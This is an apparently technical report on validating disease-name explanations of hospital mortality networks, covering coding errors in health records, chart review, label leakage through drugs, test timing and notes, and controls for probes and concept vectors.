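Diagnosis codes can miss an even larger share of cases when a condition is short-lived. Sato, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*, used creatinine tests to identify 663 cases of acute kidney injury at three Japanese hospitals. Diagnosis codes captured 4.1% of them. Sato and colleagues suggest that the payment system gives doctors no financial reason to record the condition, and that many cases resolve before discharge.

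The MIMIC databases have the same problem. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) estimated that hospital staff had under-coded the most frequent diagnoses in MIMIC-III by up to 35%.

### Diseases recorded by mistake

False codes are less common for many chronic diseases. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, checked codes for 23 conditions against patients' charts at the University of California, Los Angeles. When a patient had at least one code for a condition, the chart confirmed it 90% of the time on average, but only 63% for an overactive thyroid. Staff often entered codes for osteoporosis and aortic aneurysm when ordering a test, before they knew the result. Requiring two codes raised the average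 to 94% but excluded 17% to 65% of patients, depending on the condition.

Codes for heart disease can be less reliable. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that detailed review does not confirm the diagnosis in about 40% of hospital stays with heart failure as the main code. In its own sample from Massachusetts General Hospital, the diagnosis was affirmed in 48% of notes from patients with a heart failure code and 13% of notes from patients with neither a code nor a related drug. A single note may not mention every disease a patient has, so these figures probably overstate how many codes are false. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, only 33% of heart attack codes matched a case that expert reviewers considered definite.

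Old diagnoses also cause errors. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* found many false positives, partly because charts still listed past events as current.

Even careful coders disagree about what to include. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams' codes for the same 110 outpatient visits. Of all the codes that either team chose, both chose 73%, or 77% after auditors removed the indefensible ones. If the two lists are equally long, a 73% overlap means each contains about 84% of the other's codes. A precision of 84% may therefore be close to the best achievable against a single team's coding.

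### What these errors do to the comparison

Random errors in the record lower the scores of both the explainer and the baselines. They can hide a real signal but are unlikely to create a false one, because a code missing at random is also missing when the shuffled lists are scored.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. In the German study, 22% of patients with normal filtration but protein in the urine had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 88% of those with end-stage kidney disease. An explainer that named kidney disease only in severe cases would agree with the codes better than one that also caught mild cases. Doctors had also recorded the disease for 53% of the men who had it but only 43% of the women, so the same explainer could appear less accurate for women.

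Frequent testing may also create agreement, because it makes a recorded diagnosis more likely and gives an explainer more results to work with. Matching on the number of tests reduces this effect.

### When the explanation names an unrecorded disease

An explanation may name chronic kidney disease for a man with no kidney disease code in his record. He may not have the disease, he may have it without anyone knowing, or his doctors may know but not have coded it. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* that even reviewers of kidney research confuse "uncoded" with "undetected".

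A chart review can often determine whether a patient has the disease. Reviewers look for evidence of it in the patient's notes, test results and scans. They aren't told whether the explainer named the disease, because knowing that might make them search harder for it.

The review also needs patients for whom the explainer did not name the disease. On the Rochdale ward, 1,165 patients arrived without a kidney code, and 283 of them, or 24%, had test evidence of chronic kidney disease. An explainer that named the disease for every uncoded patient would have been right for about a quarter of them.

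To run the review, a hospital could select 100 uncoded patients for whom the explainer named the disease and 100 for whom it didn't, matched by age, sex and ward. Someone outside the review would remove the explanations and risk scores and shuffle the charts together. Two reviewers would then apply written criteria independently, and a third would settle their disagreements. Kang and colleagues divided the work similarly for half of their charts, starting with objective evidence such as laboratory results and scans, and their reviewers agreed almost perfectly.

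If the reviewers find the disease in 40 of the named patients and 15 of the others, the explainer has identified patients who were more likely to have an unrecorded disease, although it was wrong about 60 of the patients it named. If they find it in 26 and 24, the named patients were hardly more likely to have the disease than the others.

Some charts will not contain enough evidence to confirm or rule out a diagnosis. Chronic kidney disease has to last at least three months, so a repeat test after discharge can help distinguish it from a temporary injury. Both groups need the same length of follow-up. Their doctors should not see the explanations, because they would then order more tests for the patients whose explanations named the diagnosis.

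Follow-up can still mislead. Some patients die before a listed diagnosis can be confirmed or ruled out, and an explainer for a model that predicts death may list more diseases for those patients. A disease that appears a year later may have started after the hospital stay. For example, an acute kidney injury can lead to chronic kidney disease. The evaluator should report unresolved diagnoses separately and show how the score would change if all of them were right or all were wrong.

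### How patients, diseases and judges are chosen

A single perfect list proves little if someone picked it from many. Suppose an explainer listed chronic kidney disease, heart failure and diabetes for everyone, and each disease had a prevalence of 30%. If the diseases occurred independently, 27 in every 1,000 patients would have all three (0.3³ = 0.027). The real number would be higher because these diseases often occur together. The woman in the running example could be one of those patients, so the hospital needs to know how the developers chose her. Reporting results for every patient, or for a random sample, would avoid the problem.

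Choosing extreme cases can also make an explainer look more accurate than it is. Yeo and colleagues gave their language model the stays in which each pattern was most active, and a disease name that fits those stays may not fit patients in whom the pattern is weak.

Testing many diseases also lets developers select favorable results. If none of 200 diseases truly beats chance, about ten will still have a p-value below 0.05. Studies across all recorded diseases have to correct for this. Developers who publish only the successes mislead readers, so they should name the main diseases in advance and report all the results.

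Finally, someone has to judge whether differently worded diagnoses match, because requiring identical wording is too strict. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) compared the text that coding models selected as evidence with the text that professional coders had marked. About half of the pairs with no overlap still meant the same thing. The judge can be a person or a language model, but should decide only whether two terms name the same disease, as "CHF" and "congestive heart failure" do.

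A judge who decides whether a diagnosis is plausible will accept too many diagnoses. Shing and colleagues describe a note for which two coders chose entirely different codes, and a professional auditor found all four codes defensible. If plausibility were the standard, two lists with nothing in common would both count as correct.

Automated measures can also rank systems differently than experts do. Wang and colleagues compared the medical documents that their system and a rival retrieved for MIMIC-III patients. An automated measure rated 34% of the rival's documents and 22% of those from Wang's system useful for the forecast. Physicians who did not know which system had retrieved each document rated 32% of the rival's documents and 51% of those from Wang's system useful.

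The matched permutation can reveal a lenient judge. The evaluator mixes the real lists with swapped ones without telling the judge which are which. If the judge accepts 80% of the diagnoses in the real lists and 74% of those in the swapped lists, only six of the 80 percentage points are specific to the patient.

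## Finding traces of the diagnosis in the model's inputs

A model that is not given diagnosis codes may still be given other data that depend on the diagnoses. Patients with diabetes tend to have raised glucose, take certain drugs and have blood tests more often than other patients. Any of these differences could explain why the diagnoses named in an explanation are correct more often than chance would predict. Some of these differences come from the disease itself, while others exist only because a doctor already knew of the disease or suspected it.

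### Seven kinds of trace

| Trace | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The value that defines the disease | Creatinine for kidney disease; HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, for diabetes | Disease |
| Another effect on the body | Anaemia in long-standing kidney disease | Disease, though other diseases often have the same effect |
| A treatment | Metformin for diabetes | Care |
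| A test order, or the lack of one | An order for NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure | Care |
| Words in notes | "Swollen ankles" or "known heart failure" | Disease if the words describe a symptom, care if they repeat a diagnosis |
| A code entered afterwards | A billing code added at discharge | Care |
| The hospital or device | A laboratory's way of rounding results | Only where the patient received care |

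Records of a patient's care can be strong evidence of a disease. A metformin prescription usually indicates diabetes more reliably than one high glucose reading, since acute illness and steroids also raise glucose. But doctors usually prescribe metformin after diagnosing diabetes, so a model that relies on the prescription is using the doctor's conclusion and would miss undiagnosed diabetes.

Measurements of the body also reflect treatment. Dialysis lowers creatinine and insulin lowers glucose, so a network can detect some effects of treatment from blood tests alone. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) makes this point and also describes an earlier model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they had asthma. Those patients did better because they received more aggressive treatment.

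### Is it a diagnosis to infer kidney disease from creatinine?

For the woman in the running example, the most obvious trace is creatinine. Doctors use it, with age and sex, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood.

On one view, a network that turns high creatinine into "kidney disease" has only restated its input, which a simple threshold could also do. Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*. They trained a network to diagnose dementia and, as a side task, to detect nine other conditions, including diabetes. They left glucose, HbA1c, cholesterol and triglycerides out of its inputs because those values define conditions the network had to predict.

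One objection is that doctors also use creatinine to diagnose kidney disease, and this is not considered merely restating a blood test. Creatinine alone does not define the disease. A muscular young man can have a higher level than a frail woman with damaged kidneys, and 48 hours of data cannot show that a problem has lasted three months, as chronic disease requires. To identify *chronic* kidney disease correctly, a network also needs clues such as a steady creatinine level and anaemia. Whether an input is circular can depend on the task. Otapo and colleagues excluded cognitive test scores from the part of their network that diagnoses dementia, because doctors use those scores to make the diagnosis, but allowed them in the part that forecasts later decline.

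The two sides disagree partly about what "diagnosis" means, but an evaluator can use data to settle whether the hidden state contains more information about kidney disease than creatinine does. The evaluator can fit a simple model that predicts chronic kidney disease from creatinine, age and sex, then compare its AUROC with that of a probe on the hidden state.

A more direct comparison uses only patients with similar creatinine. Suppose 200 patients have values between 2.5 and 3.5 mg/dL, of whom 120 have chronic disease and 80 have only a recent kidney injury. If the probe's AUROC for distinguishing these groups is 0.5, it has found nothing beyond the creatinine, and the explanation should refer to "high creatinine" instead of "chronic kidney disease". An AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the hidden state contains other information that helps distinguish the two conditions. That information could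 still come from a trace of care, such as how often staff repeated the test.

### How much one drug reveals

The network in the running example receives no drug data, so suppose that a second network does, and that its inputs include metformin, a common first treatment for type 2 diabetes. In a hypothetical hospital, 25% of patients have diabetes. Of these, 60% take metformin. So do 2% of the other patients, for reasons such as polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient on metformin has diabetes:

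P(diabetes | metformin) = (0.60 × 0.25) / (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75) = 0.150 / 0.165 ≈ 0.91

Among 1,000 patients, 150 people with diabetes and 15 without it take metformin. An explainer that named diabetes only for these 165 patients would have a precision of 91% without using any glucose results. Its recall would be 60%, because another 100 patients have diabetes but don't take metformin. Not taking metformin is also informative, because it lowers the probability of diabetes from 25% to 12%.

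A probe could also do well from the drug alone. If the hidden state contained nothing about diabetes except whether the patient takes metformin, the best probe would have an AUROC of 0.79. Krähenmann and colleagues obtained about the same average, 0.777, across 50 disease categories without any drug data. A score in this range is therefore not enough to tell which kind of trace produced it.

The 91% also depends on local prescribing habits. Suppose another hospital prescribes metformin to 10% of patients without diabetes, perhaps to prevent it in people at high risk. Then 150 people with diabetes and 75 without would be taking the drug, and the probability would fall to 67%, even if diabetes affected the body in the same way at both hospitals.

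Real prescriptions vary in how much they reveal about a diagnosis. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) used drugs alone to predict whether an emergency department would admit a patient. For 44 patients, the explanation was furosemide, a treatment for heart failure, and the hospital admitted 36 of them. An explainer could easily translate furosemide into "heart failure", although doctors also prescribe it for fluid retention caused by kidney or liver disease. For another 103 patients, the explanation was a contrast agent given before some scans, which showed that a doctor had ordered a scan but not what the scan found. The hospital admitted 31 of these patients, close to the overall rate of 28%.

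### Test orders and missing results

Even without drug data, a grid of laboratory results shows which tests staff ordered and when. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having the test was associated with a patient's chance of surviving three years, after adjustment for age, sex and race.

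The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) as predictors. Either the result or the timing improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

White blood cell counts show how this can happen. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived for three years. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 p.m., even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Early-morning tests are also more common among people already in hospital, which explained some but not all of the difference.

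Among the tests most relevant to the running example, Agniel and colleagues found that timing predicted survival better than the result did for creatinine, glucose and HbA1c. The result was the better predictor for NT-proBNP and BNP, a related heart failure marker. Testing habits related to kidney disease and diabetes may therefore help a network trained on deaths more than those related to heart failure. But the study included outpatients, and the pattern could differ in intensive care, where staff run many tests on a schedule.

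Lipton and colleagues used data from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles to train networks to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 variables, including heart rate, glucose and urine output. One network received the measurements with the gaps filled in, and another received only markers of which values were missing. The average AUROC was 0.806 for the first and 0.783 for the second.

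| Diagnosis | AUROC from measurements | AUROC from missingness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure requiring dialysis | 0.855 | 0.904 |
| Stable type 1 diabetes | 0.711 | 0.936 |
| Heart failure | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid) | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Low blood sodium | 0.571 | 0.878 |

The second network detected kidney failure and low sodium fairly well from the pattern of other measurements, even though neither creatinine nor sodium was among the 13 variables. The individual figures are imprecise because the tenth of stays reserved for testing would have included only about 25 children on dialysis, 14 with heart failure and seven with stable type 1 diabetes. Like the ECG networks, these networks were trained on diagnoses, so their results show what information the inputs contain, not what a mortality model would learn from them.

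Filling in missing values does not hide which ones were missing. When Lipton and colleagues replaced every missing value with zero, the average AUROC was 0.813, slightly higher than with more realistic values. They suspect that the network learned to treat zeros as missing. Filling gaps by repeating the last measurement leaves a different clue, because real measurements seldom stay exactly the same. The researchers suggest that this information may be impossible to hide completely from a powerful enough network. They also doubt that it should always be hidden, since doctors reading a chart infer what their colleagues suspected from the tests they ordered.

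### Codes and notes written after the fact

Some inputs reveal a diagnosis because staff recorded them after making it. Researchers call this label leakage through time. For instance, a model might predict at 48 hours whether a patient will die, but receive a procedure code that staff entered at discharge. The model's scores would then depend on information that nobody will have when they use the model on a new patient.

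In a larger dataset of 154,580 emergency patients, Krause and colleagues found that adding final diagnoses to the inputs raised the best AUROC from 0.68 to 0.88, and that diagnoses replaced drugs in almost all the explanations. They suspected such leakage because doctors decide whether to admit a patient at the time of the final diagnosis. They judged the model without diagnoses more useful, though less accurate, because it could make a prediction earlier.

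The most common explanation in the new model was the diagnosis "Unspecified". This label came from an old policy that let doctors omit the diagnosis for patients they admitted, so the network had learned a documentation rule.

Billing codes can also depend on treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of albumin, an expensive fluid. Patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis, while patients who receive cheaper fluids have the code only in the most severe cases. An explainer that named sepsis whenever a patient received albumin would match the codes partly because albumin is expensive.

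Notes are especially hard to clean. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery. They used timestamps to remove notes written too late, then trained a language model to predict from the remaining notes whether a patient would go home the next day. The model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Such words can come from a doctor's own prediction that the patient will probably go home tomorrow. The timestamp filter also used each patient's discharge date, which nobody knows at the time of a real prediction.

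Cho and colleagues then used SHAP to find the most influential words, masked those related to discharge in the training notes and trained a new model of the same kind. The new model relied less on these words and gave better-calibrated probabilities, but it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. The researchers acknowledge that a model may infer a masked word from its context. For example, if "diabetic" were masked in a patient's notes, "foot clinic" might still reveal the diabetes. Another option is to suppress such signals inside the model, which requires changing its hidden state.

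A simple check can detect some leakage. Otapo and colleagues deleted everything after a given visit, recalculated the inputs and predictions for that visit, and checked whether they changed. Any change would mean that later data had affected an earlier prediction. This check cannot catch an entry with the wrong timestamp or a note that anticipates what happens next.

### Hospitals and devices

Data can also contain traces of where they came from. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound to map tissue properties such as blood oxygen. They examined four machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors.

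The researchers corrected the images to remove as many of these differences as they could. A network could still identify which machine had produced an image with an AUROC of 1.0, and with an AUROC of 0.98 when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres.

They also trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. In some training sets, most images of people with the disease came from one machine and most images of healthy people came from another. The stronger the link between disease and machine, the more the networks relied on which machine had produced the image. When the link was perfect, the predictions depended only on the machine.

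A network could also identify the laboratory from blood test results, because laboratories use different equipment and round their results differently. If the network trains on data from a dialysis centre and a small general hospital, it could make a good guess at which patients have kidney disease from the laboratory alone.

### Removing inputs and retraining

An evaluator can estimate how much each kind of trace contributes by removing it, retraining the model and repeating the explanation:

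1. For each diagnosis, ask a clinician to sort the inputs into the seven classes before anyone sees the results.
2. Train the full model several times from different random starting points. Measure how well its explanations match the records and how well a probe recovers each diagnosis.
3. Remove one class of input and everything calculated from it. Removing metformin, for example, also means removing it from any count of the patient's drugs.
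4. Retrain the model from scratch with the same settings, and fit a new probe.
5. Produce new explanations without showing the removed inputs to the explainer.
6. Compare the scores on the same patients, and report how well each version predicts death.

Blanking an input in the original model would be quicker, but it can create combinations of data that were absent from its training, as Otapo and colleagues warn about their own tests with blanked inputs. Step 5 matters because a language model that still has access to the drug chart could name diabetes even if the retrained network contained no information about it.

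The timing of tests is the hardest trace to remove. The evaluator can keep only variables that staff measure on a fixed schedule, such as heart rate. If the evaluator fills in missing values instead, they can use a small model to try to distinguish measured values from filled-in ones. If it succeeds, the timing information is still there.

Suppose the test gives these results for the second network, the one that receives drug data:

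| Inputs | Probe's AUROC for diabetes |
|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
| All except drugs | 0.74 |
| All except drugs, glucose and HbA1c | 0.56 |
| Age and sex only | 0.55 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.74 means that drug data add information about diabetes that the network does not get from its other inputs. Most of the remaining information depends on glucose and HbA1c, so the dispute about restatement applies to it. Without those values, the hidden state contains hardly more information about diabetes than the patient's age and sex do.

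A score that stays high after a removal is harder to interpret. The disease's effects on the body may be enough to reveal it, or the probe may be relying on another proxy, as it can with urea when creatinine is missing. Removing several classes of input together helps distinguish these possibilities. If the explanations remain accurate while the probe's score falls to that of a probe given only age and sex, the explainer may be supplying the diagnosis.

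Retraining also produces a different network, which may learn to use anaemia only because creatinine, the more convenient input, is no longer available. The removal test therefore shows which inputs are sufficient to recover a diagnosis, but not which ones the original network relied on.

The results of Otapo and colleagues suggest that inputs may carry little signal about a diagnosis once its obvious traces are absent. For the 1,739 people with data on the nine other conditions, their network received brain volumes, brain scans, spinal fluid markers, creatinine and demographics. It did not receive drugs, personal medical history or the laboratory values that define the conditions. The mean AUROC for the nine conditions was 0.565, ranging from 0.512 for diabetes to 0.634 for coronary artery disease. Most of the remaining signal came from demographics.

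However, the researchers did not train a version that included the missing inputs, so this was not a full removal test. The network may have done poorly because brain scans reveal little about diabetes, or because the side task had little weight in training. Only 162 people had diabetes, and the average AUROC over three training runs was somewhat higher, at 0.551. Still, the network could barely detect some diagnoses even though it was trained on them. A mortality model lacks that training, although its laboratory values may be more informative.

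### Patients in whom the proxy and the disease disagree

A second test examines the original network, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. It uses discordant patients, who have the proxy without the disease or the disease without the proxy. In the metformin example, 15 of every 1,000 patients take the drug but don't have diabetes, and 100 have diabetes but don't take the drug.

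The evaluator calculates how often the explanation names diabetes in these two groups and in the two groups where drug and disease agree. Invented percentages show three possible results:

| Group | Patients per 1,000 | The explanation follows the drug | It follows the disease | It follows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and metformin | 150 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Metformin only | 15 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
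| Diabetes only | 100 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Neither | 735 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

If the explanation appears for patients who take metformin, whether or not they have diabetes, the hospital should describe it as detecting metformin. If it appears for patients with diabetes, whether or not they take metformin, the drug cannot be the main source, but another proxy could be. For example, many people with diabetes take insulin instead of metformin, so the evaluator should also look at those who take no diabetes drug. A mixed result means the explanation depends on both metformin and something else related to diabetes.

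Bender and colleagues made a similar comparison, with the imaging machine as the proxy. After training on data in which machine and disease were correlated, their network tended to classify images from one machine as diseased and images from the other as healthy, even when that was wrong. A network trained on balanced data showed no significant difference between the machines.

For the network in the running example, the evaluator could use test orders in the same way. Some patients have an NT-proBNP test because a doctor suspects heart failure, but the result is normal. If the explanation names heart failure for these patients far more often than for similar patients who never had the test, it probably reflects the doctor's suspicion.

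Discordant groups, such as patients who take metformin without having diabetes, are often small. If the explanation names diabetes for 12 of 15 such patients, the rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%. That would rule out a true rate of 10%, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation depends on the drug alone or on the drug and something else. The 100 patients with diabetes who don't take metformin would give a more precise estimate.

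Errors in the record are an even bigger problem. Suppose the record misses 20% of patients with diabetes, whether or not they take metformin. Thirty of the 150 patients with diabetes who take the drug would then be recorded as not having the disease, and the group who seem to take it without having diabetes would grow from 15 to 45. Two thirds of that group would really have diabetes, so an explanation that named diabetes only in patients who have it would still name it for most of the group and would seem to follow the drug. Someone has to review the charts of discordant patients before drawing any conclusion.

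The patients in these groups are also unusual. People without diabetes who take metformin may be young women with polycystic ovary syndrome, or people whose glucose is already somewhat high. Doctors avoid metformin when kidney function is very poor, so people with diabetes who don't take it may be sicker than those who do. Matching patients on age, sex, glucose and kidney function makes the comparison fairer but shrinks the groups further.

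### Patients at another hospital

A hospital where doctors prescribe or test differently can provide more discordant patients. The evaluator applies the network, probe and explainer there without retraining them, and checks whether the explanations still match the records.

Bender and colleagues simulated such a change by varying the link between machine and disease in their test data. The network trained on linked data did well when the test data had the same link or a stronger one, but its performance fell as the link weakened and then reversed. The performance of the network trained on balanced data was stable throughout.

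A fall in performance at a new hospital suggests that the explanations depended on local habits, but precision can also fall just because a disease is less common there. If prescribing habits are the same but 10% of patients have diabetes instead of 25%, the probability that a patient on metformin has diabetes falls from 91% to 77%. The evaluator should therefore compare measures that do not depend directly on prevalence, such as the AUROC or the share of patients with diabetes whose explanations name it.

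Differences in coding, laboratory equipment and patients can also lower the scores. Fitting a new probe on the second hospital's patients helps narrow down the cause. If the new probe recovers the diagnosis well where the old one failed, the hidden state still contains information about the diagnosis, although it may come from a different proxy.

Good results at a second hospital are reassuring only if that hospital prescribes drugs or orders tests differently. A network that detects only metformin would do equally well at any hospital that prescribes the drug in the same way. Before trying the network at the second hospital, the evaluator should therefore measure how often each hospital gives metformin to patients without the disease and how often it orders the relevant tests. Agniel and colleagues caution that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals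 they studied, because care can differ elsewhere.

Getting a similar score on a second dataset also tells us little when the original score was poor. When Otapo and colleagues applied their network to people from a separate study, the mean AUROC for eight of the nine other conditions was again 0.565, only slightly better than chance. The second result therefore does not show that the network had learned anything about these conditions that holds in both settings.

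For the running example, a second hospital would be particularly useful if it ran the same blood tests on every intensive-care patient at the same times. Whether a patient had a test would then reveal almost nothing about what the doctors suspected. If the explanations still named the right diseases as often as before, test orders could not be the reason.

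## Checking probes, concept vectors, sparse features and attributions

The disease name could still come from the explainer even after prescriptions and test orders have been ruled out as its source. Each method of attaching a disease name to a patient can add information of its own, so each needs a separate control.

| Method | Where the disease name comes from | What the method can add | Main control |
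|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Diagnosis codes of other patients | What the probe learns for itself from those codes | Random labels, raw inputs and an untrained network |
| Concept vector | A person who picks a group of patients and names it | Any other difference between the groups | Vectors built from random groups |
| Nearest disease | A fixed list of diseases | A match for everyone, because something is always nearest | Patients without the disease |
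| Sparse autoencoder | A person or language model that reads examples | A name that fits only those examples | An untrained network and new patients |
| Attribution | A reader who sees which inputs mattered | The reader's medical knowledge | Readers who don't know the diagnosis |
| Correlation with the risk score | Patients' records | Shared causes, such as obesity | The same analysis on a simple severity score |

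### How a probe names a disease

To build a probe for chronic kidney disease, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Run the finished death predictor on every patient and save each hidden state h, without changing the network.
2. Split the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping each person's admissions together.
3. Fit q = σ(a · h + b) to the diagnosis codes of the training patients. Here q is the estimated probability of kidney disease, a is a list of weights and b is a constant.
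4. Use the validation patients to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
5. Calculate the AUROC on the test patients.

An explanation can then list kidney disease for any patient whose q is above a threshold.

The formula resembles the last step of the death predictor, p = σ(w · h + c), but has different weights. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes the same contrast in a language model that reads clinical notes. The model's answer was almost exactly a weighted sum of its final hidden state, with weights fixed in pre-training. The probe used the same hidden state, but the researchers fitted its weights to the recorded outcomes. A probe can therefore make good use of numbers that the model's own output does not use. The researchers had to pool patients with different cancers because separate probes were unstable in small groups.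 Probes for rare diseases are likely to have the same problem.

### Random labels and selectivity

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself from almost any detailed representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed detecting this by measuring selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only memorise the tags.

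| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

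This control needs a change to work for patients. The same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag and use it again. Test patients do not appear in the training data, so if every patient had an independent random label, any probe would score about 0.5 on the test set, however powerful it was. The labels therefore have to follow something that patients share, such as their ward.

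*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this type for language models that solve problems in steps. In one, all hidden states from the same position in the chain of steps get the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. In the other, the researchers shuffle the real labels among hidden states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

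The shuffled version is easy to adapt to wards. Suppose 60 of 100 patients on a cardiac ward have heart failure, and 20 of 100 on a medical ward. A classifier based on the ward alone would have an AUROC of 0.71. If the evaluator shuffles the heart failure labels within each ward and trains a new probe on them, that probe can still reach 0.71 because each ward keeps its own rate. A probe that scores 0.80 on the real labels therefore has a selectivity of only 0.09, and most of its advantage over guessing could come from information about the ward.

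Researchers disagree about what selectivity should be used for. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that an evaluator who wants to know how much information a representation contains should always choose the most accurate probe, even a complex one, because a weaker probe gives a looser estimate. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing that helps with random labels.

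The two sides partly measure different things. A simple, selective probe shows that a disease is easy to read from the hidden state, while the most accurate probe gives a better estimate of how much information about the disease is there. A hospital can report both. Low selectivity means that the evaluator can't tell what the probe's success was based on, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. It doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks information about the disease.

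### Raw inputs and untrained networks

Once training has fixed the network's weights, the hidden state depends only on the patient's inputs. It therefore cannot contain more information about a disease than the inputs do. In symbols,

I(D; H) ≤ I(D; X)

where D is the disease, H the hidden state and X the inputs. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel and colleagues used this result to show that BERT, a language model, cannot add information about grammar to a sentence. They also compared BERT's representations with a control that kept only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, their estimates favoured BERT in only five of 11 languages.

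A network can still make information easier to use, which may be why Krähenmann and colleagues' linear probe beat logistic regression on the raw measurements. A more flexible model might have found the same information in the raw data.

*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) shows a larger change inside MedFound, a medical language model. Linear probes predicted diagnoses in MIMIC-III with a score of 0.57 at the first layer and 0.87 at layer 32, on a measure that gave credit for clinically related answers. Each layer works only from the output of the one before, so the model rearranged its information about the patients rather than gaining more. It may also have moved some of that information to the part of the layer that the probe used.

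The evaluator therefore needs at least two comparisons. One is a flexible model trained directly on the raw inputs. The other is a probe on a network with the same structure but random weights. Random weights scramble a patient's measurements without necessarily destroying the information in them, so a probe on an untrained network can do surprisingly well. Some invented AUROCs for chronic kidney disease show three possible outcomes:

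| What the classifier receives | Training helped | Training made no difference | Training lost the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hidden state after training on deaths | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state with random weights | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Age and sex | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Kidney disease is recoverable in all three cases, since the trained network always beats age and sex. But only the first column suggests that learning to predict death made the disease easier to detect. In the last column, training discarded much of the information about the disease.

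The choice of random weights can affect the result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds in language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. On some measures, networks with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than the network with its original starting weights did. An evaluator should try both rescaled random weights and the original starting weights, with several random draws of each.

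### Concept vectors

A concept vector also starts with a linear classifier. The evaluator collects the model's hidden states for patients with kidney disease and for a control group, then fits a classifier that separates the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest, scaled to length one.

The evaluator then calculates how the predicted risk would respond to a small step in that direction:

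S(x) = ∇g(h) · v

Here g is the part of the network that turns the hidden state into a prediction, and ∇g(h) lists how quickly the prediction changes with each number in h. A positive S means a small step towards "kidney disease" would raise the predicted risk for that patient.

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted this method to hospital data that change over time. Their network used MIMIC-III records to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.798. One of the concepts they tested was the patient's sex, which was not an input to the network.

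Another was "antibiotics", which they used as a proxy for sepsis. They built the vector from patients who had received any of 18 drugs, so it separates patients by treatment. "Sepsis" is the researchers' interpretation, and changing that label would not affect how well the classifier works.

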